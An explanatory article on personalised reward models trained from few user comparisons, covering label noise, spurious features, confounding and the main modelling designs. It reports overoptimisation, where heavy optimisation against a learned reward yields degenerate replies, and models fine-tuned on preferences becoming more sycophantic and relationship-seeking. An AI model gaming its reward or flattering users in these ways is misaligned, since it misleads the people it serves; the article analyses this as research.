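# Reward models personalised from few examples: spurious preferences and overoptimisation

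## What a personalised reward model is and how it can go wrong

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those choices, and use it to steer a chatbot towards responses that score well. A personalised reward model uses one person's own feedback to predict that person's preferences, so its scores depend on who is asking.

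*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes personalisation as a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users. Personalising well is hard because few people will ever supply more than a few dozen choices, and a reward model trained on so few can easily learn a chance pattern as if it were a preference. A system that optimises the model's scores then amplifies the error.

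### From ten choices to a score

Hanne, an invented user, asks a chatbot about her garden. Ten times, she gets two responses to the same question and clicks the one she prefers. Each click is a comparison. She wants the answer in the first sentence and the explanation after it, and exactly one response in each pair is written that way. She picks that response nine times and clicks the wrong one by mistake the tenth time. In eight of the ten pairs, the response she picks is the shorter one.

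The usual way to turn clicks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r for a given user, and that the chance of her choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

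*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes training as finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 adds about 0.13 to that sum, while a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 2.13, so wrongly ranked pairs influence the parameters more.

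Hanne's case is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the reward model's only input is which response is shorter. The best fit is the difference in reward that makes the predicted probability equal the observed share. That share is eight in ten, so the difference is ln(8/2), or 1.39. If the only input is which response opens with the answer, the share is nine in ten and the difference is ln(9/1), or 2.20. Without the slip on the bus, the second share would have been ten in ten, and there would be no finite best fit because the difference would grow towards infinity. The standard guard against this is a penalty on large weights.

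Real reward models have far more inputs. In the set-up that Bose and colleagues use, an existing reward model converts each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers can serve as the reward. Ten comparisons are too few to determine 4,096 weights. Some set of weights will almost always reproduce all ten of Hanne's clicks, even if she tossed a coin each time. This is why Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, reject training a separate model for each user, and why most methods learn most of the model from all users and only a few numbers from the individual.

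A score is also meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt carry the same information as scores of 1 and 0 on another. So Hanne's reward model can rank responses to one question, but a high score doesn't show that a response is good.

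### From a score to a response

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which leaves the language model unchanged. Hanne asks when to prune her apple tree, the language model writes N responses, and she sees the one with the highest score. If three responses score 0.4, 1.1 and 1.9, she sees the third, and the predicted chance that she would prefer it to the second is σ(0.8), or 69%.

Reinforcement learning from feedback does change the language model, which is called the policy in this role. The policy writes responses, the reward model's scores serve as rewards, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) subtracts the penalty β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] from each reward, where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started as, and β sets the penalty's strength. Averaged over the policy's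 own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from π₀. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

Reward-guided decoding falls between these two. As the response is being written, the system combines the language model's probabilities for the next word with reward scores for the possible continuations, and uses the result to choose the next word. *Drift* (2025) personalises responses this way. It doesn't require retraining the policy, but the reward scores must be informative even when the text is unfinished.

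The last option, in-context personalisation, trains no model on the user's data. Hanne's history, or a summary of it, goes into the prompt, and the language model infers her preferences from it. Deployed products typically work this way, according to Kirk and colleagues' *PRISM-X* paper. Such a system may have no explicit score, but the model can still infer the wrong preference from ten clicks.

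### Why anyone wants a personal reward

Pooling people's preferences can hide how they disagree. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of them scores the direct response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, whether the population consists of two groups with firm preferences or people who all waver. In both cases, best-of-N sampling will pick the direct response for everyone. If there are two groups, the minority gets the wrong style every time, and more pooled data does not help.

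Gârbacea also argues that pooled rewards are easier to exploit, because averaging over contradictory signals creates spurious patterns. That may be true, but a personal model avoids the contradictions by leaving out most of the data, and chance patterns are more likely in small samples.

How much a personalised reward model can gain over a non-personal one depends on the people and the task. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the room for personalisation from below by how well a non-personal model already predicts a user's choices, and from above by how consistent those choices are. Where people agree with each other, or where their own choices are inconsistent, even a perfect personal model would add little.

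The best test with real people gives only modest support to the case for personalisation. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier and had each of them talk, blind, to four models: one off the shelf, one with a description of the user in its prompt, one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and one that added to this fine-tuning a component learned from the individual. The fine-tuning used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the individual component added only a marginal gain over pooling. Tastes may have shifted in two years, which would hurt the individual model more than the pooled one. Still, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference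 Heterogeneity*, reached a similar result without the delay: on two datasets of real users, their per-user terms brought no reliable gain in predicting held-out choices. They caution that this does not show that individual preferences are absent. The differences may be too weak for the method to find, or may take a form it does not look for.

### Why the data are thin, and where they come from

A language model can generate unlimited responses, but a person has to read two of them to make each comparison. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons to learn one shared notion of a good summary, and even at that scale, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Hanne will never make that many comparisons. Research on this problem often uses three datasets, each an imperfect substitute for data from someone like her.

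For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to have six conversations with chatbots, mostly about values or controversial subjects. In the opening turn, participants rated up to four responses from different models on a scale of 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses per turn. The dataset contains 68,371 rated responses by 21 models from 2023. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines persistent user identities, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several responses per prompt. It also finds that users disagreed widely. Even for the model they disagreed about least, users' average ratings had a standard deviation above 13 points. Some of that spread must come from people using the scale differently,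 which doesn't affect which response they would choose.

The number of comparisons per PRISM user depends on who is counting:

- Bose and colleagues split 1,286 users into two halves and train on about 3.8 examples each.
- *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) counts every possible pair within a turn, filters for contestable questions, and ends with 723 users and a median of 22 comparisons.
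- Eldagla and colleagues keep 1,029 users, with a median of 15 comparisons each in the test portion alone.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) takes only the highest- and lowest-rated response from each interaction, for 1,246 users.

Four ratings make six pairs, but these are not six independent judgements, so the larger counts overstate how much data there is. Each user provides little data by any count. *Drift* puts the maximum at 50 instances per user and says this is too few to build a trustworthy reference reward model for any user.

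Reddit TLDR is the summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, in which paid annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues keep 40 annotators with about 4,000 comparisons each, but train on only 100 or 150 per person to simulate scarce data. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators to agree with the researchers, which made sense for setting a shared standard but makes the labels unhelpful for studying individual taste. Dong and colleagues find that the five most prolific annotators match the majority label 81% to 87% of the time. They also doubt that people agree with themselves more than about 90% of the time, so personalisation can probably improve accuracy on this dataset by only a few percentage points.

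*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) has seven tasks, including movie tagging, product rating and headline writing. The user history in each consists of the person's own past texts or labels, with no comparisons. Average histories range from about 18 tweets to 287 news articles. Retrieving relevant items from the history and adding them to the prompt improved results by 12.2% on average without any training. Gârbacea rightly cites gains on LaMP as evidence for personalisation, but they show that a history helps a model imitate its author, and are little evidence of whether a reward model can learn what someone likes to read.

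### Three faults

Label noise occurs when the recorded choice is not the one the user would make on reflection, as with Hanne's click on the bus. Near-ties are a more common source, and PRISM has many of them because, after the first turn, both responses come from the same model and resemble each other. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for slips, so a misclick counts as evidence that the two responses are close in quality. Noise is also hard to measure. The researchers on the TLDR project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, but their disagreement reflects both carelessness and real differences in preference, and only asking the same person twice would separate the two.

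A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the user's choices but isn't what she cares about. For Hanne it is brevity. Some spurious features arise purely by chance. If one response in each pair has an irrelevant property and the other lacks it, the property will correlate with at least eight of ten clicks, positively or negatively, about 11% of the time. With twenty independent properties of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is about 90%. These coincidences become rarer with more comparisons.

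Other spurious preferences are built into the data, and more of the same data strengthens them. Eldagla and colleagues found an example in the public code for LoRe. A preprocessing bug gave the model chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones with the brackets and quotation marks of a programming-language list. The reward model picked the chosen response in about 98% of held-out comparisons with the bug and about 59% after it was fixed, which was no better than the off-the-shelf reward model it started from. Held-out testing could not expose the problem because the held-out comparisons had the same formatting.

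Overoptimisation happens later, during the search for high-scoring responses. The learned score is the true reward plus an error, so picking the highest score favours both good responses and responses with large positive errors. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, error makes up half of the apparent gain from best-of-N on average. The true reward still rises in that case, but it falls when the search leaves the range in which the spurious feature was harmless.

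Suppose the responses in Hanne's ten pairs ranged from 60 to 200 words, and the reward model learned that shorter is better. Best-of-3 sampling selects a 60-word reply that she likes. Best-of-1,000 selects a reply that says only "In March", which scores even higher but omits the explanation she wanted. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar pattern with real annotators. Summaries improved with light optimisation, but with heavy optimisation they became worse than they were before any optimisation.

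Noise makes this more likely because it can change which feature best fits the clicks. Opening with the answer explains nine of Hanne's clicks and brevity explains eight. One more mistaken click, on a pair where the answer-first response was longer, would reverse those numbers, and the wrong explanation would fit better than the right one. A single mistaken click among ten can therefore change what the system optimises, whereas its effect would be negligible in a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

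Some bad outcomes don't fit neatly under any of these faults. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded those traits when they rated the conversations, so the labels were arguably accurate and the model learned the preferences they contained. But short-term choices between responses don't show whether the same people would endorse the result after a year of use.

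## Judging how much one user's choices can tell

Hanne would not repeat some of her ten clicks. A developer should estimate how many before fitting a reward model, because bad labels are hard to detect afterwards. When *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped the labels on 10% of a public set of comparisons, the reward model's ranking accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Asking Hanne to review her own clicks doesn't help much either. Wu had 50 people choose between two chatbot responses and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and 91% of the time they did not report the swap. One participant praised a rejected response as "specific and accurate" although it contained plain factual errors. A better check is to show people the same pair again later and count how often they pick the same response.

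### Asking the same question twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeated their choices. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair was written with stored facts about the person and the other without, and neither kind won consistently. Three days later, ten of these people judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68.0%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) where they had first called a response "much better", and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

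With only 75 pairs, these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 57% to 77% overall, 60% to 84% for "much better" and 41% to 74% for "slightly better". If the true rates for the two categories were equal, a gap at least as wide as the observed one would still occur about one time in six. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairs as independent when they came from only ten people.

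The agreement rate could well be lower in everyday chatbot use, because the researchers screened 100 candidate pairs per person and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences. But they also counted a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as disagreement, which is a stricter test than counting only reversals.

Compared with results from much larger studies outside chatbots, 68% is slightly low but not unusual. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reran eight political science experiments in which people choose between two invented profiles, such as two candidates or two housing developments. When the first question was repeated a few minutes later, agreement ranged from 73% to 81%. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) found that, across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents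 changed their answer.

### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that a user has a definite preference in every pair, and that each recorded label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two labels for the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. With 68% agreement, e = (1 − √0.36) / 2 = 0.2, so about one label in five is wrong. The confidence interval for agreement corresponds to error rates of about 13% to 32%. Clayton and colleagues use the same formula and get an error rate of about 15% from 75% agreement.

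The formula assumes that the right answer stays the same between sessions. If Hanne's taste changed in those three days, e comes out too high. It also assumes that the two errors are unrelated. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it, or who always clicks the left-hand response when bored, will agree with themselves for reasons unrelated to preference, and e comes out too low. Swapping the sides on the repeat, as Clayton and colleagues did, makes a left-clicking habit show up as disagreement. Jenke and King add that the method only works if the people who return for a second session are no more consistent than those who don't.

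The least plausible assumption is that every pair has the same error rate. Agreement would also be 68% if users were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. Even the best possible guess would then match the labels only 68% of the time, compared with 80% under a uniform error rate.

Users' inconsistency limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. The *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paper compares its model's accuracy of 72.8% on "much better" pairs with the users' own consistency of 73.9%, as if the second number were the upper limit. But a retest compares two noisy answers, while a perfect model's prediction would be compared with only one. If errors are spread evenly across these pairs, a perfect model would score about 85%. If users are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, it would score 74%. The model could therefore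 improve by somewhere between one and twelve percentage points.

People also differ in how consistently they choose. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), some participants gave the same answer to repeated controversial scenarios every time, and others only half the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend measuring each person's consistency with at least 15 to 20 repeated items, but even 20 are not really enough to tell which sort of user Hanne is. If she repeats 14 of 20 choices, the 95% interval for her agreement runs from 48% to 86%, which covers everything from a random user to a careful one. Twenty repeats would also use about as many comparisons as the typical PRISM user supplies in total. It makes more sense to repeat a few pairs for each of many users and apply the pooled error rate to everyone, although it will be wrong for some.

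### How many features fit by chance

With an error rate of 20%, a feature that fully determines what a user wants will match about eight of her ten recorded choices. An irrelevant feature that differs in every pair had an 11% chance of lining up that well with Hanne's clicks in one direction or the other. Counting only one direction, the probability is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%

Among 100 independent irrelevant features, about five should therefore fit as well as the real one. With more comparisons, this number falls quickly.

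| Comparisons | Matches at 80% | Irrelevant features, out of 100, expected to match that often | Irrelevant features, out of 100, expected to do at least as well as the relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

The last column is higher because the number of choices the relevant feature matches also varies by chance. About a third of the time it matches seven or fewer of the ten, and then more irrelevant features match at least as many. Both columns count only features the user appears to like, and including those the user appears to dislike roughly doubles the numbers.

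A feature that differs in only a few pairs can also mislead the model. Suppose that in only four of Hanne's ten pairs, one response has a bulleted list and the other doesn't. Even if she doesn't care about lists, there is a one-in-eight chance that her four choices will all favour the list or all go against it, and the model's training data will then show a perfectly consistent preference in those pairs.

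Real features are rarely independent, and the effect depends on what they are correlated with. Suppose the 100 irrelevant features form ten groups of ten near-copies, with word count, sentence count and number of paragraphs in the same group. The expected number that fit ten choices by chance is still 5.5, but all the features in a group fit or fail together, so the probability that at least one fits drops from over 99% to about 43%. Ten matching features from one group can look like strong evidence even though they reflect a single coincidence.

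Fifty comparisons are plenty to rule out an irrelevant feature that matches the user's choices by pure coincidence, but not one that is closely correlated with the relevant feature. If an irrelevant feature agrees with the relevant one in 80% of pairs, it will match 68% of the user's choices in the long run. Its probability of matching at least eight of ten choices is about 33%, and its probability of matching at least 40 of 50 is still about 4%. For an independent feature, the probability of matching at least 40 of 50 is about one in 84,000.

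Reward models may also be more likely to learn some wrong features than others. Wu trained models on labels after randomly swapping up to half of them. With half swapped, the labels contain no information about preference, yet the correlation between the model's scores and response length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with clean labels. If small personal datasets behave the same way, noisy labels will tend to produce a reward for length rather than for an arbitrary property.

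### What more comparisons cannot fix

If a user's preferred answers are always both longer and more concrete than the ones she rejects, her choices fit a preference for length exactly as well as a preference for concreteness. This is confounding, and unlike a chance fit, it remains no matter how many such pairs she provides.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons is a logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses. If the difference is 1 for both length and concreteness in every pair, the predicted probability of each choice is σ(w₁ + w₂), where w₁ is the weight on length and w₂ the weight on concreteness. The data can then determine the sum of the weights but not each weight separately. For example, weights of 2 and 0 predict the same choices as 0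 and 2, or as 5 and −3.

The usual penalty on large weights would set both weights to 1, whatever the user cares about. If she cares only about concreteness, half of her learned reward would be for padding. Held-out comparisons from the same source would not reveal this error, just as they did not reveal the formatting bug in LoRe's code.

Only pairs that separate length from concreteness, such as a long, vague answer against a short, concrete one, help show which of the two a user is choosing by. If exactly one feature drives her choices and her error rate is 20%, each such pair changes the odds between the two explanations by a factor of four. Starting from even odds, three choices that all favour concreteness give odds of 64 to 1 for that explanation. Pairs in which the longer answer is also more concrete don't change the odds.

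Such separation is often missing in practice. In the reward model of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two largest weights are on extra headings and relative length, ahead of every feature that describes how a response uses the person's memories. The participants may well like headings and long answers, but the researchers acknowledge that length is hard to separate from quality. Here, length may also correlate with memory use.

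### Whether there was a preference at all

The error-rate formula assumes that there is a right answer, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that often there isn't one. They borrow three ideas from survey research. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to choose anyway. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for instance when someone misreads a response or misunderstands the scale. They distinguish all three from genuine preferences, which should stay the same after a delay or a change of wording.

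Their most vivid evidence is a set of 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

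The 44 cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also a matter of judgement. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic text were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had reasoned from the start that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The data are also repeated ratings rather than repeated comparisons, so a participant who rates more generously on one day than another may still prefer the same response on both.

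Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can reasonably score different responses differently. In the main count, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and only 65 of those 136 had identical responses. The 56.4% figure comes from a much wider pool.

To test whether inconsistency matters, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. They classed people as inconsistent if their ratings varied widely among prompts on the same theme, relative to their ratings overall. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's main finding is that excluding inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

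That percentage is probably too high. The paper's appendix describes a simulation with random panels of five people. Verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The dataset has 150 prompts, according to *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), so filtering out the inconsistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure came from. The consistency measure is also flawed, because someone who sees real differences between prompts on the same theme will look inconsistent, while someone who calls them all terrible will not. *PluriHarms* (2026) also covers only how people in the United States judge prompts, which differs from one user's taste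 in responses.

Still, 11% is enough to show that filtering changes whose views count, as well as removing noise. With a personalised reward model, a developer can't filter Hanne out of her own model. A developer who suspects that her clicks are mostly non-attitudes can only give them less weight and rely more on what other users prefer.

### The case for keeping unstable choices

An unstable choice can still reflect a preference. If Hanne would pick the shorter answer in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be defensible. The Bradley–Terry model suits this case because it predicts probabilities rather than fixed choices.

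Jenke and King go further and argue that much of the inconsistency in surveys is a normal part of how people decide. In one experiment, they told respondents that one candidate had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Always voting for that candidate is the best strategy, but 45% of respondents did something else. An invented election with nothing at stake may exaggerate this inconsistency, but the result shows that people can be inconsistent even when they know which option is more likely to be better.

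If a person picks one response with probability p each time, the chance of a changed answer is 2p(1 − p), which is the error-rate formula with p in place of 1 − e. So 68% agreement fits a user with firm preferences and a 20% slip rate, and it also fits a user who makes no slips but leans 80 to 20. It fits the mixture of certainties and coin tosses too, and further repeats do little to distinguish that mixture from the other two. If users judged every pair four times, all four answers would agree in 41% of pairs under a uniform 80-to-20 lean and in 44% under the mixture.

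Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating all instability as weak preference, mainly because some of it comes from the wording of a prompt or the order of the responses. A reward model should not learn from that instability, and repeating comparisons with the wording and order varied can expose it.

For other unstable labels, giving them less weight seems better than discarding them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* set aside the "slightly better" choices and built and tested its model on the 291 "much better" ones. This is reasonable with hundreds of labels but wasteful with ten. Taken at face value, the retest rates imply error rates of about 29% for "slightly better" and 15% for "much better", which makes a "slightly better" label worth about a third as much as a "much better" one. The first error rate is based on only 29 repeats, so a "slightly better" label could be worth almost nothing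 or as much as a "much better" one.

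## Choosing what to learn per user and what to share

If one label in five is wrong, ten comparisons are enough to reliably estimate only a few numbers about Hanne. A developer has to choose which ones, and learn the rest of the reward model from other people's feedback.

### How much to fit to each user

A separate reward model for every user is the most personal design and needs the most data. Adapters reduce the storage this takes. A low-rank adapter keeps a model's large weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this gives 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Ten clicks are still too few to determine 65,536 numbers. Giving Hanne only her own final layer, on top of a model that everyone shares, still leaves 4,096 numbers to determine.

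At the other extreme, a global reward model fits nothing to Hanne and gives her the average taste. Most published methods lie in between.

| Design | What is specific to a new user | Numbers to fit per user |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rank-8 adapter, one matrix | Both thin matrices | 65,536 |
| Separate final layer | All its weights | 4,096 |
| Weighted sum of shared features | One weight per feature | 8 to 32 |
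| Mixture of prototype users | The share of each prototype | 1, with two prototypes |
| Inferred latent vector | A vector that a shared network computes from the user's comparisons | 0 |
| Global reward model | Nothing | 0 |

The middle rows show typical sizes. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested existing methods, using two prototypes for one, eight shared features for another and sixteen for a third.

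### The factorised reward model

The weighted-sum design splits the reward into a part that belongs to the user and a part that everyone shares:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y) = w_u1 f_1(x, y) + … + w_uk f_k(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, f turns the two into k numbers called features, and w_u holds user u's k weights. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(w_u · [f(x, A) − f(x, B)])

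Suppose there are two features, one for opening with the answer and one for brevity, and Hanne's weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Response A opens with the answer and B doesn't, but A scores 0.6 lower on brevity. The difference in reward is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the model predicts she will choose A 77% of the time. For a user with weights of −0.5 and 1.5, the same features give a difference of −1.4 and a predicted 20% chance of choosing A.

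Developers usually learn these features from many raters' comparisons, each tagged with an anonymous rater number, rather than writing them by hand. They search for the features and weights that together make the recorded choices most probable, then freeze f. For a new user like Hanne, only her k weights are unknown, and finding them is an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences in her ten pairs. That problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

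Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, replaced the last layer of a small language model with one output per feature and trained it on about 61,000 comparisons from simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and the model had to learn features that could express those tastes. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices.

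They also refitted only the last layer of a global reward model to each new rater's ten comparisons, which did no better than leaving the model unchanged. When half the raters like a property and half dislike it, their preferences cancel out in global training, whereas training with rater IDs can turn the property into a feature with positive weights for some people and negative weights for others. A developer who never stored which person made each comparison therefore can't expect to personalise the model later just by refitting its last layer.

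The simulated raters suit the method unusually well, because their preferences are weighted sums, as the method assumes, and they never choose the wrong response by mistake. In a second experiment, eight or ten public reward models stood in for users, and the reward-feature model matched or beat the global one in most cases after 50 comparisons. But the researchers had first removed every pair on which two or fewer of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority, and a global model handles those pairs best.

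A learned feature may be a blend of length, warmth and formatting, so Barreto and colleagues go too far when they suggest reading each feature as a criterion that people use. Eldagla and colleagues show, for their own version of the model, that a developer can remix the features in any reversible way, adjust the weights to compensate, and get exactly the same rewards. The data therefore determine a user's total reward but not the individual features.

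LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, uses the same formula. In its simplest form, each feature is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers from an existing, frozen reward model. The main difference is that each user's weights must be zero or more and add up to one. This keeps the weights from growing without limit when a user's history is perfectly consistent. But with a single feature, every user's weight is one, so all users get the same ranking. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users with opposed tastes. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second feature, in effect the first one reversed, to match that.

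### Prototype users and inferred vectors

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of K prototype users. In the first of their two versions, every user has an ideal point, and a response's reward falls with its squared distance from that point:

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖², where a_u = w_u1 p_1 + … + w_uK p_K

All users share the prototypes p_1 to p_K and the mapping f. The user's weights are again zero or more and add up to one. An ideal point gives the reward a peak, which could help stop Hanne's answers from getting shorter and shorter. If her ideal were 80 words, a two-word reply would score badly. But ten pairs of longer responses might not be enough to locate that peak.

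The second version measures how closely a response matches a mixture of K prototype directions that depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the factorised form, with one feature per prototype.

PAL reaches 91.6% accuracy on new users of Reddit TLDR from ten comparisons each, compared with about 55% for an earlier personalised method. However, the labels in that test were based on summary length. A majority group always preferred the longer summary, and a minority always preferred the shorter. PAL had two prototypes, so it only had to work out which of the two groups each new user belonged to. Ten comparisons are enough for that, since going with the majority of ten would pick the right group about 98% of the time even if 20% of the labels were wrong. The result shows that prototypes work when people fall into a few opposed groups. On a public dataset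 of real choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues report that one prototype was enough to beat the previous best model. They attribute this to strict labelling rules making the raters too alike.

A developer can also assign each user to a single group instead of a mixture of groups. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse this approach in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Using more groups fits individuals better but leaves less data for each group.

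Variational preference learning (VPL) skips the fitting step for new users. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), a shared encoder network converts a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over vectors, and the reward model takes a vector from that distribution as an extra input. LoRe fits weights to Hanne's clicks, while VPL interprets her clicks using what the encoder learned from other users. The vector can also affect the reward in more complicated ways than a weighted sum allows. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* splits each user's comparisons into one set for inferring preferences and another for applying them, so the model can't succeed just by copying the labels it has seen.

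The extra flexibility has not produced a clear advantage. When Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce VPL's published test, their weighted sum scored 61.6%, compared with VPL's reported 61.5%.

The VPL paper describes a problem that also applies to other methods. The fitted rewards can have very different scales for different users, because the more consistently someone chooses, the larger the fitted differences in reward. If one policy serves all users with the same KL penalty, the rewards of consistent users will push it further from the reference model.

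### Why sharing reduces the data each user must supply

If 1,000 users each have their own 4,096 weights, there are about 4.1 million numbers to learn. If they share eight features instead, f has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers and the users have 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 weights. Together, that is about 41 numbers per user. With 100,000 users, it falls to about 8.3 per user, of which 8 are the user's own weights.

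Sharing also leaves fewer features that can match a user's choices by chance. With eight independent irrelevant features instead of 100, the number expected to match at least eight of Hanne's ten clicks falls from 5.5 to about 0.4.

Park and colleagues turn this into a theorem about how much true reward a user loses because the system has learned from limited data. With N users, n comparisons each and the constants left out, the loss is at most about

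√( k × (complexity of f) / (N × n) + k / n )

The first term shrinks as other people contribute data. The second depends only on the number of comparisons the user has made (n) and the number of features (k), however large the language model is. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than √(k/n). Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons, or a quarter as many features if those are still enough to describe people.

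The theorem's scaling is useful, but the theorem is almost no help in choosing n because one of its constants grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. If rewards run from −2 to 2, k is 8 and the remaining unspecified constants are set to 1, the term for the user's own data stays above 4 until there are more than 2,000 comparisons per user. No policy can lose more than 4 on that scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for anyone like Hanne. The guarantee also covers only a cautious policy, which the developer optimises against the least favourable reward that still fits the data. It doesn't cover best-of-N with one fitted set of weights.

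The proof needs four main assumptions:

- Every user's true reward is a weighted sum of some set of k features that the model is able to learn.
- The training users' weights vary in all k directions.
- Two sets of features that predict nearly the same rewards are nearly the same features, apart from a rotation.
- There is enough data for averages in the sample to be close to the true averages.

The second assumption is easy to violate. If everyone in the training data who likes warmth also likes brevity to the same degree, training can learn the combination but cannot separate the two. A new user who likes only warmth will then get a reward model that rewards both.

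Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for their first version of PAL, restricted to linear mappings. The number of comparisons needed per user grows with the number of prototypes K, whereas in earlier theory it grew with D, the length of the list of numbers that describes a response. For existing users, the result requires a population on the order of D², which is about 17 million people if D is 4,096. The proof also assumes that the responses in each pair are random points on a sphere, which is very unlike real chatbot responses.

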